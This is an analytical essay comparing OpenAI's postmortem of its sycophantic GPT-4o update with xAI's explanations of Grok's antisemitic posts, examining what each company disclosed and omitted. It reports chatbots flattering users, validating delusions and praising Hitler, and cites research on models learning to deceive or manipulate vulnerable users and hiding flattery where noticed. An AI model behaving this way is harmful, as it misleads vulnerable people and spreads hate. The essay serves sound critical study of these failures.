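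The second post's title, "Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy", and its opening statement that OpenAI "didn't catch this before launch" describe an oversight. Further down, the company describes choosing between two kinds of evidence. Both descriptions can be true, because OpenAI could have missed the sycophancy and still overruled testers who sensed that something was wrong. But a reader who stops after the opening will learn only about the oversight.

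### Whether launching was unreasonable

The decision is easier to condemn after seeing the screenshots than it was in the week before the launch, when OpenAI had good results and a vague complaint. Lambert estimates that a company checks something like hundreds of signals before a release, and nearly all of OpenAI's looked strong. He adds that odd models are common in AI development and that it can be very hard to tell what is off about them. Researchers also spend their careers improving measurable scores, so they tend to trust a number over a gut feeling.

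OpenAI also did not say how often testers call a model slightly off, which supports the objection. If they say it about half of all candidates and most of those turn out fine, stopping the release every time would block many good updates. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell how strong a warning the remark was.

There was a case against launching even without knowing how bad the result would be, because the A/B test could not have resolved the testers' doubt. Nothing in OpenAI's posts suggests that anyone there expected the model to praise people for stopping their medication.

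A test result is useful evidence about a suspicion only if it would probably have been different had the suspicion been true. If seven in ten real improvements do well in A/B tests, and so do seven in ten flattering models, a company can't tell from a good result which kind of model it has. OpenAI's tests of this update had the same problem. The company had just started to reward the model for pleasing users, and it then checked the model by measuring whether it pleased users, so a model that had learned to flatter would easily pass.

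Later experiments support this. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that participants rated the quality of flattering answers about 9% higher than that of other answers, both in imagined situations and in live conversations. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose one to continue with. The flattering one received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

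OpenAI could not have read either study in April 2025, so it would be unfair to judge it by them, but it could have read earlier ones. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) presents tests of five assistants, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers asked each assistant for feedback on arguments, poems and mathematics, then asked again about the same texts after revealing what the user thought of them. The assistants consistently adjusted their feedback to suit the user. The researchers published their test sets, so any company could use them.

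Five months before the launch, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) reported that models trained directly on the approval of simulated users reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to pick out those users and behave properly with everybody else. An A/B test mostly gives an average over all users, which could hide that behaviour. Simulated users are a crude stand-in for real ones, and the researchers set out to study extreme behaviour, so their work did not predict the April update, but it did show that thumbs-up data needed careful handling.

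OpenAI knew of the risk of sycophancy without outside research. By its own account, staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while", and under its Model Spec, the model should not be sycophantic. The company had also added a signal that could worsen the problem, had no test for sycophancy, and had heard from experienced staff that something felt wrong.

OpenAI presented the question as whether to withhold the update on the strength of subjective doubts alone. It could also have delayed the launch for a few days, asked the doubters to show it the answers that bothered them, and compared the new model with the old one on the public test sets. Those sets might not have caught the problem, since they mainly measure whether a model changes its answer to suit the user, and this model also praised people unprompted. But a short delay would have done little harm compared with the risk to 500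 million weekly users. Given what OpenAI says it knew, it was unreasonable to launch without first finding out what the testers had noticed.

### How Willison, Lambert and Adler reacted

Willison, who had found OpenAI's first post thin, was "delighted" with the second and compared it to a good postmortem for a service outage. Lambert expected people to cite it as one of the best summaries of how companies decide to release a retrained model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that he respected the company's decision to say plainly that it had run no evaluations for sycophancy. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a blog commentary, reproduces his message.

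Willison and Adler differed on what had gone wrong. Willison thought OpenAI's biggest miss was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe check, while Adler blamed a missing test. Before the second post, Adler had told Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, that the behaviour clearly contradicted OpenAI's own Model Spec, which has a section on sycophancy. Afterwards, posting as sjadler (2025), he wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that the company "hadn't run the right tests" and so did not know that its model was disobeying its goals.

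OpenAI's account supports both diagnoses, but they call for different repairs. Adding a test for sycophancy would catch the next flattering model, but not a fault that nobody has thought to measure. Overruling testers calls for giving their judgement more power over releases. The *Post Mortem* commentary would have given them a veto, so that OpenAI could launch a model they objected to only after finding out why it felt off and persuading them. That seems the more important repair, because the vibe check exists to catch what the tests miss and serves no purpose if good test scores always override it.

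Adler, who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, wondered what a sycophancy test would have shown if the company had run one, but he doubted that a test would be enough. He also warned Goldman that training a model not to flatter may teach it to avoid flattery only where people would notice.

Several well-respected people Lambert knew in AI believed that OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose and backed down only when users complained. Lambert thought they had mistaken a training and evaluation error for malice. He had talked to leading people who train models' behaviour at several companies, and they were not remotely thinking about keeping users hooked. OpenAI had made its training more complicated faster than it had extended its tests.

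His evidence covers the people who train models, but others also took part in the decision. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that return visits had become an important measure at OpenAI by that spring. But the company could have ended up with flattery without wanting it, by choosing from several candidates the model that users liked best.

The same commentary quotes a more sceptical reader, John Pressman, who thought the second post was better than nothing but gave too little detail to show whether OpenAI had made a routine slip or had a grave problem. His complaint is fairer about the training than about the decision to launch, because OpenAI disclosed enough about that decision to show that it had relied on the wrong evidence.

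### What the posts answer

The six questions from the previous section get these answers from OpenAI's two posts.

1. Can outsiders check the stated cause? No. OpenAI named a plausible cause but published no ablation, no weights and no description of the primary signal. By 30 July 2025 Georgetown Law found that it had also published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged any independent verification. Outsiders cannot test the model either. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), the newest version of GPT-4o that OpenAI has preserved as a fixed copy for developers dates from November 2024, five months before the update, and the company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

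2. What did the company know before release? OpenAI answered this one best. It knew that some testers had doubts, that sycophancy was a risk, and that its release process included no test for it. It did not share what the testers had actually reported.

3. Who decided to release, and on what grounds? OpenAI gave the grounds, which were the positive signals from users in the A/B test. It did not give the role of the person or group that decided, and Georgetown Law lists this among its open questions.

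4. Which earlier assurance was wrong? OpenAI identified none. It conceded that it had not announced the update in advance, because it expected a "fairly subtle" change, and that its release notes had contained too little information. That is an admission of having told users too little. It does not withdraw anything that OpenAI had told them about testing. The closest it came was to write that it had thought it had "all the right ingredients in place", which corrects its own belief rather than a claim to the public.

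5. What remains unfixed? OpenAI admitted that its offline evaluations were neither broad nor deep enough, that it reviewed a model's general behaviour less rigorously than recognised safety risks, and that its tests would never catch everything. It did not disclose whether it would go on using thumbs ratings as a reward signal.

6. Would a broken promise be visible? Mostly not. OpenAI committed to blocking launches over bad behaviour even when A/B results look good, but the public does not see testers' reports and so would not learn that the company had overruled them again. Its promise to announce even subtle updates is easier to check, because users can notice a change that OpenAI has not announced.

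## xAI's explanation of Grok's antisemitic posts

In the week after 8 July 2025, xAI and Musk gave several conflicting explanations of Grok's posts, variously blaming the users, the instructions and the model. OpenAI, by contrast, gave one explanation of its failure and then expanded it.

### The statements of 8 and 9 July

In its announcement on the Grok account at about 7 PM Eastern time on 8 July, xAI promised to clean up Grok's posts. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025), it added that it "is training only truth-seeking" and that X's millions of users helped it to "quickly identify and update the model". *No, Grok, No*, by the AI blogger thezvi, reproduces the rest of the sentence, which ends "where training could be improved".

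This statement implied that Grok's training was at fault and that xAI would fix the model. Three days later, xAI blamed something else without correcting its first account.

An hour before the announcement, the account had blamed "an earlier model iteration". If the chatbot wrote that, it is not evidence, because, as thezvi points out, a language model does not know such facts about itself. Unreliable statements about the incident continued for days. The Intercept (2025) reported that Grok was telling users that the incident had never happened. After the account came back, it called MechaHitler "a bug-induced nightmare we've exterminated", according to Engadget. xAI published its formal apology under the same name as the denials and the jokes.

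On 9 July, Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too "eager to please and be manipulated, essentially." This explanation is close to what OpenAI had called sycophancy in April, and it is partly right. Users did goad Grok, and thezvi warns that a message to Grok can carry invisible instructions, so a screenshot may not show everything the user asked for. But people had been trying to provoke Grok since its launch in 2023. Musk did not explain why it had become so much easier to manipulate that week, or why some of the Nazi references were unprompted.

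### How xAI said it happened

xAI answered the first of those questions in the thread it posted late on 11 July. *Groks instructies*, a Dutch web page, preserves a long copy, and its central passages match those that Engadget and Willison quoted.

According to xAI, the code update of 7 July "triggered an unintended action" and began adding eleven old instructions to the ones Grok was already following. Most were harmless, such as those telling Grok to leave out links, reply in the language of the post, and make clear when it was guessing. Others gave it a personality, calling it "maximally based" (internet slang, popular on the right, for voicing unfashionable opinions without embarrassment) and telling it not to defer blindly to "mainstream authority or media".

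xAI's engineers then looked for the instructions that mattered by running ablations. Suppose they replay 200 hostile threads and, with all eleven old lines in place, Grok writes a hateful reply in 40 of them. They delete the rule against links and still get 40, so that rule makes no difference. They delete the line about tone and get 12, so that line is one of the culprits. These numbers are invented, since xAI published none of its own. It reported only the result, which was that three lines had done the damage:

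- Grok should "tell it like it is" and was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- Grok should pick up on how a post sounds, what it is about and which language it is in, and match all of this in its answer.
- "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging", without repeating what the post already contained.

The line about tone matters most to xAI's explanation. On X, Grok usually replies in threads that other people have started. If a thread is hostile to Jews and Grok has to reflect its tone, the reply will probably be hostile too. That reply becomes part of the thread, so the next person who tags Grok gives it an even more hostile text to reflect. xAI wrote that the lines made Grok "reinforce any previously user-triggered leanings, including any hate speech". It added that Grok had ignored its "core values" in order to be engaging.

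This mechanism is plausible and fits many of the posts. Grok's wording also suggests that the old instructions were active. When it embraced the name MechaHitler, it called itself "engineered for maximum based output", according to thezvi, which is very close to the old instructions' phrase "maximally based". xAI did not list that instruction among the three it blamed. Its ablations may have ruled the instruction out as a cause, or the instruction may have affected Grok's vocabulary more than its opinions.

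The mechanism explains the unprompted posts less well, since a bot can mirror hatred only if it encounters some. It also doesn't explain where Grok got the antisemitic content, since none of the eleven lines mentions Jews, surnames or Hitler.

In the copy of the thread, xAI never used the words "Jewish", "antisemitic" or "Hitler". It repeatedly called the responses or their causes "undesired", referred to "extremist views", "hate speech" and "unsavory posts", and apologised for "horrific behavior" without describing it. Willison introduced the passage on the three lines as Grok's account "presumably trying to explain Mecha-Hitler".

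### The "politically incorrect" line that xAI had already published

The old instructions were added to the prompt that xAI had edited over the holiday weekend, which already told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. That line was public, and many people blamed it for the posts. xAI did not mention it in its thread.

| | The old line that xAI blamed | The line that xAI had published |
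|---|---|---|
| Wording | "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" | "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" |
| What it affects | Grok's manner towards certain people | The claims Grok makes |
| Condition | None | Claims must be "well substantiated" |
| After the posts | Deleted | Removed from Grok 3's prompt on 8 July, but present in Grok 4's |

The wording differs in a way that favours xAI. A model that follows the published line literally has to support its claims, and praise of Hitler has no support. Thezvi called the line "pretty innocuous" in intent, if that was all xAI had changed, and was very confident that adding it to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have caused anything like these posts. He had not tested this, but his expectation is consistent with the cause xAI named.

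In practice, the published line's condition that claims be substantiated is weaker than it looks, because Grok itself judges whether a claim has enough support. Thezvi quotes a thread in which a user asked Grok whether Hollywood films were full of propaganda against white people. Grok replied that this was "substantiated by extensive critiques". When another user asked which group was behind it, Grok named Jewish executives and wrote that "critics substantiate" their influence on films. Both replies use a form of the word "substantiated" from the published line, though this may be a coincidence.

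Thezvi places that exchange before the posts about Hitler. If Grok wrote it before 11 PM on 7 July, the old instructions did not cause it, and Grok was already repeating an antisemitic theory under a prompt xAI had deliberately chosen. xAI's account begins at 11 PM, so it leaves out the days before. In Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of the AI education nonprofit CivAI, attributed Grok's new partisan answers to the published edit. An X user whom thezvi quotes added that the edit had also removed lines telling Grok to be careful with X posts and web results. With those lines gone, Grok was then instructed to reflect the tone of X posts.

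xAI could have settled this by running the ablation in the other direction, keeping the old lines and removing the weekend's changes. It may have done so, since it wrote of "multiple ablations and experiments", but it reported no result for the published line. Its actions do not settle the matter either. xAI took the line out of Grok 3's prompt on the day of the posts, and launched Grok 4 a day later with permission to be politically incorrect. *Don't Change My View* (2025), a study of bias in language models, reproduces the line in Grok 4's original prompt. After the apology, The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* found it again in the revised instructions, with a demand for "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". If xAI thought the line harmless, it had no need to tighten it. If it thought the line had contributed, its thread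 left out part of the cause.

Another of the old instructions raises a similar puzzle. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that a prompt update in May had included an instruction not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media, which is nearly the same as one in the old code that Grok ran on in July. Grok had evidently worked under something like that instruction for weeks without calling itself MechaHitler. xAI did not disclose when it had previously used the three lines it blamed, or how Grok had behaved at the time.

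### "Independent of the underlying language model"

If the old lines had once been harmless, something else must have changed. xAI ruled out an obvious candidate, a change in the model, when it called the cause "independent" of the model.

The claim can mean two things. It may mean only that the update of 7 July did not alter the model's parameters, which is probably true. Thezvi noted that, by all reports, Grok went wrong in public but not in private conversations, and xAI wrote that the fault affected no other service built on its models. If retraining alone had made Grok praise Hitler everywhere, people would have seen it in private too. Public and private conversations also differed in other ways, though, because private users were not talking to Grok in the middle of someone else's argument.

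xAI's ablations cannot show that nothing was wrong with the model, though many readers will have understood the sentence to mean that. The ablations changed the instructions and, as far as xAI described them, kept the same model throughout. In the invented example above, Grok wrote 40 hateful replies to 200 threads with the old lines. Suppose it wrote none without them, and engineers then gave the same lines and threads to another company's model. If that model also wrote about 40 hateful replies, the instructions would be dangerous in any chatbot, and the broad version of xAI's claim would hold up. If it wrote one, the instructions would have caused the hateful replies only in combination with something in Grok. xAI reported no such comparison.

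ChatGPT provides a rough comparison. The old "vibe" line in its system prompt resembles the instruction that xAI considered harmful, but ChatGPT did not start praising Hitler. The comparison has limits, since ChatGPT answers one person in private and its prompt did not tell it to offend anybody. Still, it shows that a model can be told to mirror its users without adopting all of their views.

A prompt can only bring out what a model is already able to write. The three lines asked Grok to be blunt, fit in and be engaging, which would not lead a person to recommend camps. The theory about surnames, the catchphrase and the choice of Hitler came from the model's training. The Intercept attributed such output to models learning from social media. Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute told Czopek that Grok had learned partly from X posts, which can be full of misinformation. On 21 June, Musk had asked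 X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to use in Grok's training. The replies included claims that second-hand smoke is not real and that Michelle Obama is a man. Nobody outside xAI knows whether any of this material was used to train the model that was answering on 8 July.

Thezvi thought the most likely cause was fine-tuning, also called post-training. He suspected that xAI had tried to push Grok to the political right and had ended up with something much worse. He mentioned research on "emergent misalignment", in which a model that learns to give harmful answers in one narrow field, such as computer code, starts to give them in others. He offered this explanation as a guess before xAI had explained anything. xAI's thread contradicts it, but readers can't tell from the thread which explanation is right. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4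 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), xAI still published no system cards when Grok 4 came out. Other companies use these documents to describe how they trained and tested a model.

xAI has a reasonable defence. Engineers usually call the thing that changed the cause, even when other conditions had to be present as well. OpenAI blamed its new model and not the "vibe" line, because the model was new and the line was old. By the same rule, xAI could blame the code, which changed on the night before the trouble. But the rule works only if a company considers everything that had changed. Musk had announced a significant improvement to Grok on 4 July, and xAI had rewritten the prompt that weekend. xAI's thread mentions neither, so readers cannot tell whether the improvement involved new training.

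The difference also matters to people who use Grok. If a few careless sentences can make a model praise Hitler, deleting them does not change the model, and another careless sentence may have the same effect. Musk complained the day after the thread that the system prompt could not overcome the "garbage" in the foundation model. His complaint did not address the incident directly, but it is hard to reconcile with the broad version of the claim. In a New York Times test reported by The Decoder, new prompts also shifted many of Grok's political answers, but not all of them.

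### The separate problems of Grok 4

xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July. When people asked it for its surname, it sometimes answered "MechaHitler". On 15 July xAI explained, in a statement Willison reproduces, that the model has no surname, so it searched the web and found the viral jokes about what Grok had called itself a week earlier. By then xAI had been deleting Grok's posts for a week, but other people's jokes and reports about them were still online.

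The other problem was that when somebody asked "What do you think?", Grok 4 reasoned that an AI has no opinions but that it came from xAI, and looked up what xAI or Musk had said. Willison had seen this when he asked for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok 4 searched X for Musk's posts on the subject before answering. When the question was whom "one" should support, it gave a longer answer with a range of sources.

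xAI changed the prompt to deal with both problems. It told Grok that its answers must come from its "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or "past Grok", and that it could not trust outside sources about its own identity. It published the edits. In a comment inside the prompt, which The Decoder reported on 13 July, xAI's developers had also written that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works".

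This admission concerns a newer model and a different fault, so it does not disprove what xAI had written two days earlier, but it shows that a model's behaviour can depart far from its instructions. Nobody had told Grok 4 to consult Musk, and its official prompt asked for sources representing all sides of a controversy. xAI accepted that rewriting the prompt was only a partial remedy for Grok 4, but gave no reason to think that a shorter prompt was enough to fix Grok 3, which had done something far worse.

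### Sixteen hours

xAI was unusually exact about time. It disabled Grok on X at about 3:13 PM Pacific on 8 July, which agrees with the 16 hours it gave for the life of the fault.

xAI was vaguer about when it noticed the posts. It said staff "observed undesired responses" on the morning of 8 July and "immediately began investigating". Even if they saw the first one just before noon, Grok kept posting for more than three hours afterwards. xAI did not explain the delay. Finding the faulty lines takes time, but xAI could switch off the account without knowing which lines were faulty, as it did that afternoon.

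The U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) counts more than 100 repetitions of one antisemitic trope within an hour. xAI said its staff monitor the bot, and they could have spotted this with a program that counts phrases. But the letter does not give the time of that hour, so it may have come shortly before the shutdown. A few ugly answers among thousands may also have looked like ordinary misbehaviour at first, and xAI still stopped Grok much sooner than OpenAI withdrew its flattering update.

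xAI's stated reason for the shutdown was "increased abusive usage of @grok". It also wrote that it had rebuilt the system "to prevent further abuse". Both phrases put the blame on users, in a thread that elsewhere blames the company's own code.

### What xAI wrote about testing

Between the apology and the technical explanation, xAI said it follows "standard procedures" to evaluate changes to Grok before releasing them on X. A new model first goes through many tests of its "raw intelligence and general hygiene". xAI then connects it to the @grok account and tests the whole system, with red teaming, for truthfulness and behaviour. These tests include trying Grok's special system prompt "against the distribution of personas on X", which presumably means the kinds of people who use the site.

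The description is in the present tense and covers changes in general. xAI does not say there whether the change of 7 July went through any of these steps. Because xAI brought up its procedures while explaining what had gone wrong, a reader would naturally take the passage as an assurance that it did.

There are at least three possibilities. The update may have gone through the full procedure and passed, in which case the tests missed a bot that copies the tone of hostile posts, although xAI says it tries out the prompt on the kinds of people who write them. Someone may have skipped the procedure, perhaps because the update changed some code and was not meant to change the prompt, in which case xAI does not always follow the procedure it described. Or xAI may have run the tests without the old lines, which appeared only when the code ran on the live site. The third possibility is the most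 favorable to xAI and fits its word "unexpectedly", but it would still mean that xAI tested a different prompt from the one its users got.

xAI must have known which of these was true, or could have found out from its own records in less time than the ablations took. Two months earlier it had promised that employees could not change Grok's prompt without review, so readers had a particular reason to ask. A single sentence would have answered them, and xAI instead described a procedure that may or may not have been followed.

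### How the July statements answer the six questions

1. Can outsiders check the stated cause? Partly, and better than they can check OpenAI's. xAI published all eleven instructions, including the eight it did not blame, and anyone can give them to a model and see what happens. It did not publish the results of its ablations or the code that added the lines. Willison also found that the line about offending people appears nowhere in the history of the prompts xAI had published, so outsiders cannot confirm when xAI used it.

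2. What did the company know before release? xAI did not answer. It did not state whether anyone had reviewed the update, whether anyone knew that the old instructions were still in the code, or whether staff had worried about the weekend's changes to the prompt.

3. Who decided to release, and on what grounds? xAI wrote that an update "was implemented", without a role, a reason or even the purpose of the update. It had once gone to the opposite extreme. In February 2025, after Grok received an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, the xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin blamed a colleague who had come from OpenAI and had not absorbed "xAI's culture", as Czopek recounts. Giving the role of whoever approved the July update would have told readers more than the silence did, without exposing anyone to that kind of treatment.

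4. Which earlier assurance was wrong? xAI identified none. It restated its testing procedures without saying that they had failed or that somebody had bypassed them, and it did not withdraw its suggestion of 8 July that training was to blame.

5. What remains unfixed? On the public Grok account, nothing, by xAI's account. It had deleted the instructions and replayed the threads that had set Grok off to confirm that the problem was gone. It did not consider whether the model would react in the same way to other instructions. On Grok 4 it was more open, since it published the comment that the model still needed a fix.

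6. Would a broken promise be visible? Only one of them. xAI reported that it had added "observability systems and pre-release processes", which nobody outside could recognise if they existed or miss if they did not. It also promised to publish the account's new prompt, and readers can check that. But the lines it blamed had reached Grok through code, without ever appearing among the published prompts. Willison recommended that xAI publish every prompt automatically when it goes live, because the company was still doing so by hand.

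## What employees, users and outside tests added

Employees, users, researchers and lawyers have since answered some of the questions that OpenAI's posts and xAI's thread left open. They have answered far more about ChatGPT than about Grok.

When new facts come out, it helps to ask why the company's own account lacked them. The company may not have known a fact when it wrote the account (ignorance), may have chosen words that also cover something milder (vagueness), or may have known the fact and left it out (omission). Harrow, the invented maker of the medication app, would have shown ignorance if its testers' reports of double reminders had sat unread in an inbox, and vagueness if it had written that "early feedback was mixed". In the example, a manager read the reports and Harrow published nothing about them, which is omission.

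A company's account should be judged against what people at the company knew when it was published, because by then the company had reason to ask around. In a large company, one team can know something that the people drafting the statement never heard. That excuse is weaker for a postmortem than for most documents, because a postmortem is meant to find out what the teams knew.

### Who told the New York Times what

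Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, but each claim about the April update comes from only a few of them.

| Finding | Who supports it | OpenAI's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Users in the A/B test were likelier to return daily to HH, the candidate OpenAI released | Four employees | The users who tried it "liked it" |
| The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said HH felt off | One member of that team | "Some expert testers" felt the behaviour was slightly off |
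| That team opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy | Three employees | Sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing |
| GG, the model OpenAI restored, was sycophantic too | The reporters, citing a public post by Altman | Users now had "more balanced responses" |

Some of the employees spoke with OpenAI's approval and may have wanted to make the company look good. Others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs, and readers cannot tell whether a given person ran the A/B test or only heard about it. The reporters published none of the messages or test results behind these claims. But several people agree on the main points, their account fits what OpenAI had already admitted, and the article includes the company's replies on other matters but no denial of these claims. It seems reasonable to believe the employees about what happened but to be more careful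 about exact words and dates, which people remember badly after six months.

### Return visits

OpenAI explained its decision to launch by citing "positive signals from the users who tried out the model", which most readers would take to mean thumbs-up ratings. According to the four employees, the signals also included how often people came back. The post covered this only vaguely, by mentioning "usage patterns" elsewhere in a general list of what OpenAI's A/B tests measure.

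The detail matters because OpenAI earns more when people use ChatGPT more. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the product. He recalled that this was controversial among colleagues who were used to judging their work by whether it impressed people. By April 2025 he was overseeing the GPT-4o update. Nobody in the article claims that OpenAI launched HH to raise revenue, but it is reasonable to ask, since the company was tracking return visits.

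OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, defended the measure, saying the company pays attention to whether users return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back ...". Return visits often do reflect usefulness, but OpenAI had evidence that heavy use of its chatbot could also accompany problems. In the autumn of 2024 its safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study of 981 people recruited to use it daily. The researchers had expected the chatbot's lifelike voice to matter, but it did not. On average, the people who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes.

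The finding does not show that ChatGPT made anyone worse off, since lonely people may talk to it more. Still, it should have made OpenAI hesitate to count a rise in users' daily returns as good news. OpenAI did not mention the study in its second post. This omission looks less serious than the others, because the research was about emotional dependence and the people assessing HH may not have had it in mind.

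### The Slack channel

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the vibe check was run by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. One member said the team found HH "off". According to the article, the complaint was that HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

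The employees' account makes it much more likely that the testers OpenAI mentioned had noticed the flattery and called it a matter of tone. A team whose job is tone would naturally report over-the-top praise that way. The account also makes the warning sound stronger. "Some expert testers" could mean two people out of twenty with a hunch, whereas the article describes a verdict from the group that OpenAI had put in charge of tone.

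The Slack channel is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. If the team opened the channel before 24 April, staff had already named the problem, and the statement could be true only in the narrow sense that they did so in a chat channel and not in the test itself. It would then be a palter, a true but misleading statement, like Mary's remark about Valentino's illness.

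That conclusion is uncertain for two reasons. The article introduces the channel between the vibe check and the decision to launch, which suggests that the channel came before the decision, but it gives no date. The word "sycophancy" may also be a later label. By the time of the interviews, people commonly called the April failure a sycophancy problem, and an employee could easily have applied that name to an earlier discussion about gushing answers.

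Omission is still the best explanation, with perhaps a two-in-three chance of being right. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the date and text of the channel's first message.

Summaries of the investigation have overstated the team's warning. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that the team "warned against the release" and that management approved it anyway to prioritise engagement. In the original article, a member of the team said that HH felt off, which is not quite a recommendation to stop the release. Neither the reporters, who wrote that "performance metrics won out over vibes", nor OpenAI, which wrote "we decided to launch", identified who made the decision.

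### The model that OpenAI brought back

The most important addition is Hill and Valentino-DeVries's report that GG, the version users got after the rollback, was also too flattering. OpenAI told users on 29 April that they now had "an earlier version with more balanced behavior". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI chose GG because it had made gains in mathematics, science and coding that the company did not want to lose by going back further.

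In the post that Fortune quotes, Altman blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" but said they had "some very good parts". On the Tuesday, he announced that OpenAI had fully rolled back "the latest update" for free users. By his own public account, two updates were at fault and OpenAI withdrew one. Anonymous employees supplied the name of the other and the reason OpenAI kept it.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!* dates the restored model to November 2024, possibly because the newest fixed copy of GPT-4o that OpenAI kept for developers is from that month. This is a guess, but the evidence for GG does not depend on it.

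OpenAI's phrase "more balanced" was probably true, because it compares the restored model with HH, which was worse. But it was also likely to mislead, because someone told that a chatbot has gone back to a more balanced version will assume that the flattery has gone. The chief executive's own post contained evidence to the contrary, and neither of OpenAI's postmortems connected that evidence to the phrase. This is the most certain omission in the record, because the company plainly knew the fact it left out.

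OpenAI could fairly answer that it was still working on the problem. It wrote on 29 April that it was testing new fixes, and Altman had promised some that week. The system prompt it had rewritten on the Sunday may also have stayed in place and restrained GG, though its posts don't make this clear. But OpenAI could have admitted the problem in one sentence: "The version we have restored also flatters users more than we want, and we are working on it." That sentence would have been more useful to people who relied on ChatGPT for advice that spring than the description of reinforcement learning.

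The omission mattered because ChatGPT remained too agreeable for some people for months. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe it as a "yes-man echo chamber" for them through the spring and summer, until OpenAI released GPT-5, a less validating default model, in August. They found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. Adam Raine, a California teenager, began to talk with the chatbot about suicide in March, weeks before OpenAI released HH, and took his life in April. The withdrawn update therefore cannot explain those conversations.

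Fifty cases among hundreds of millions of users don't show how common such crises were, and the reporters could not know what would have happened to the same people without ChatGPT. People with psychosis have always found things to feed their delusions. But the cases do show that trouble of this kind also occurred outside the few days in April that OpenAI's posts covered.

### What OpenAI had seen and what it had not looked for

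In March 2025, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received many strange emails from people describing wonderful conversations with ChatGPT. The writers said it understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Altman passed the messages to a few of his deputies. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the emails "got it on our radar" as behaviour the company had not seen before.

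Kwon spoke on the record, so the emails are not in doubt. OpenAI's second post covers them only loosely, in its remark that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy "for a while". Whether this is vagueness or omission depends on whether anyone at the time connected the grateful emails about the universe with a training problem. Kwon spoke after the company had made that connection, and hindsight makes such signs look clearer than they were.

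In the same post, OpenAI said people were using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it had not seen as much even a year earlier. This is probably right about the number of such users, but people inside the company had been worried about such use since 2020. Developers could already build products on OpenAI's language model then, and Replika used it to offer artificial friends. Many customers fell in love with theirs. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing and detailed guidance. Staff argued about it in memos and on Slack, where some said adults should be free to do as they liked. OpenAI and Replika eventually parted ways. Krueger told the reporters that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

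OpenAI presented the use of chatbots for personal advice as one of its biggest lessons from April, so a reader would take it for a discovery. Given a dispute from 2020, it was closer to a neglected warning. The postmortem's omission of that dispute is a flaw, although an account of one update need not cover it, and a company might disagree in good faith about whether it belonged.

OpenAI did not know how many people its chatbot was harming. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. After releasing GPT-5, the company analysed a sample and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is 560,000 people. Another 0.15%, or 1.2 million people, may have been unusually attached to ChatGPT.

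These figures come from a later model and do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's condition. Some mental health professionals told the reporters that OpenAI may be understating the risk, since studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. OpenAI was able to produce an estimate once it started looking. In May 2025 it had no estimate, but it knew that it was not counting and could have told its users that.

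### Where the flattery came from

Outside accounts of the cause mostly support OpenAI's. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI staff met in an impromptu "war room" in San Francisco on Monday 28 April, reviewed what had gone into HH, and concluded that they had given too much weight to conversations that users liked. Georgetown Law quotes Joanne Jang, who led the Model Behavior team, telling Reddit users that OpenAI "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used user feedback.

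The newspaper's account is more certain than OpenAI's. Its reporters wrote that the teams "discovered the culprit", but four days after that meeting OpenAI was still writing that each of several changes "may have played a part". OpenAI may have softened a clear result. It seems likelier that the reporters simplified an unclear one, because separating the effects of combined training changes usually means retraining the model without each of them, and a team hurrying on a Monday would not have had time. In that case, OpenAI hedged because it did not know which changes were responsible, but there is little evidence either way.

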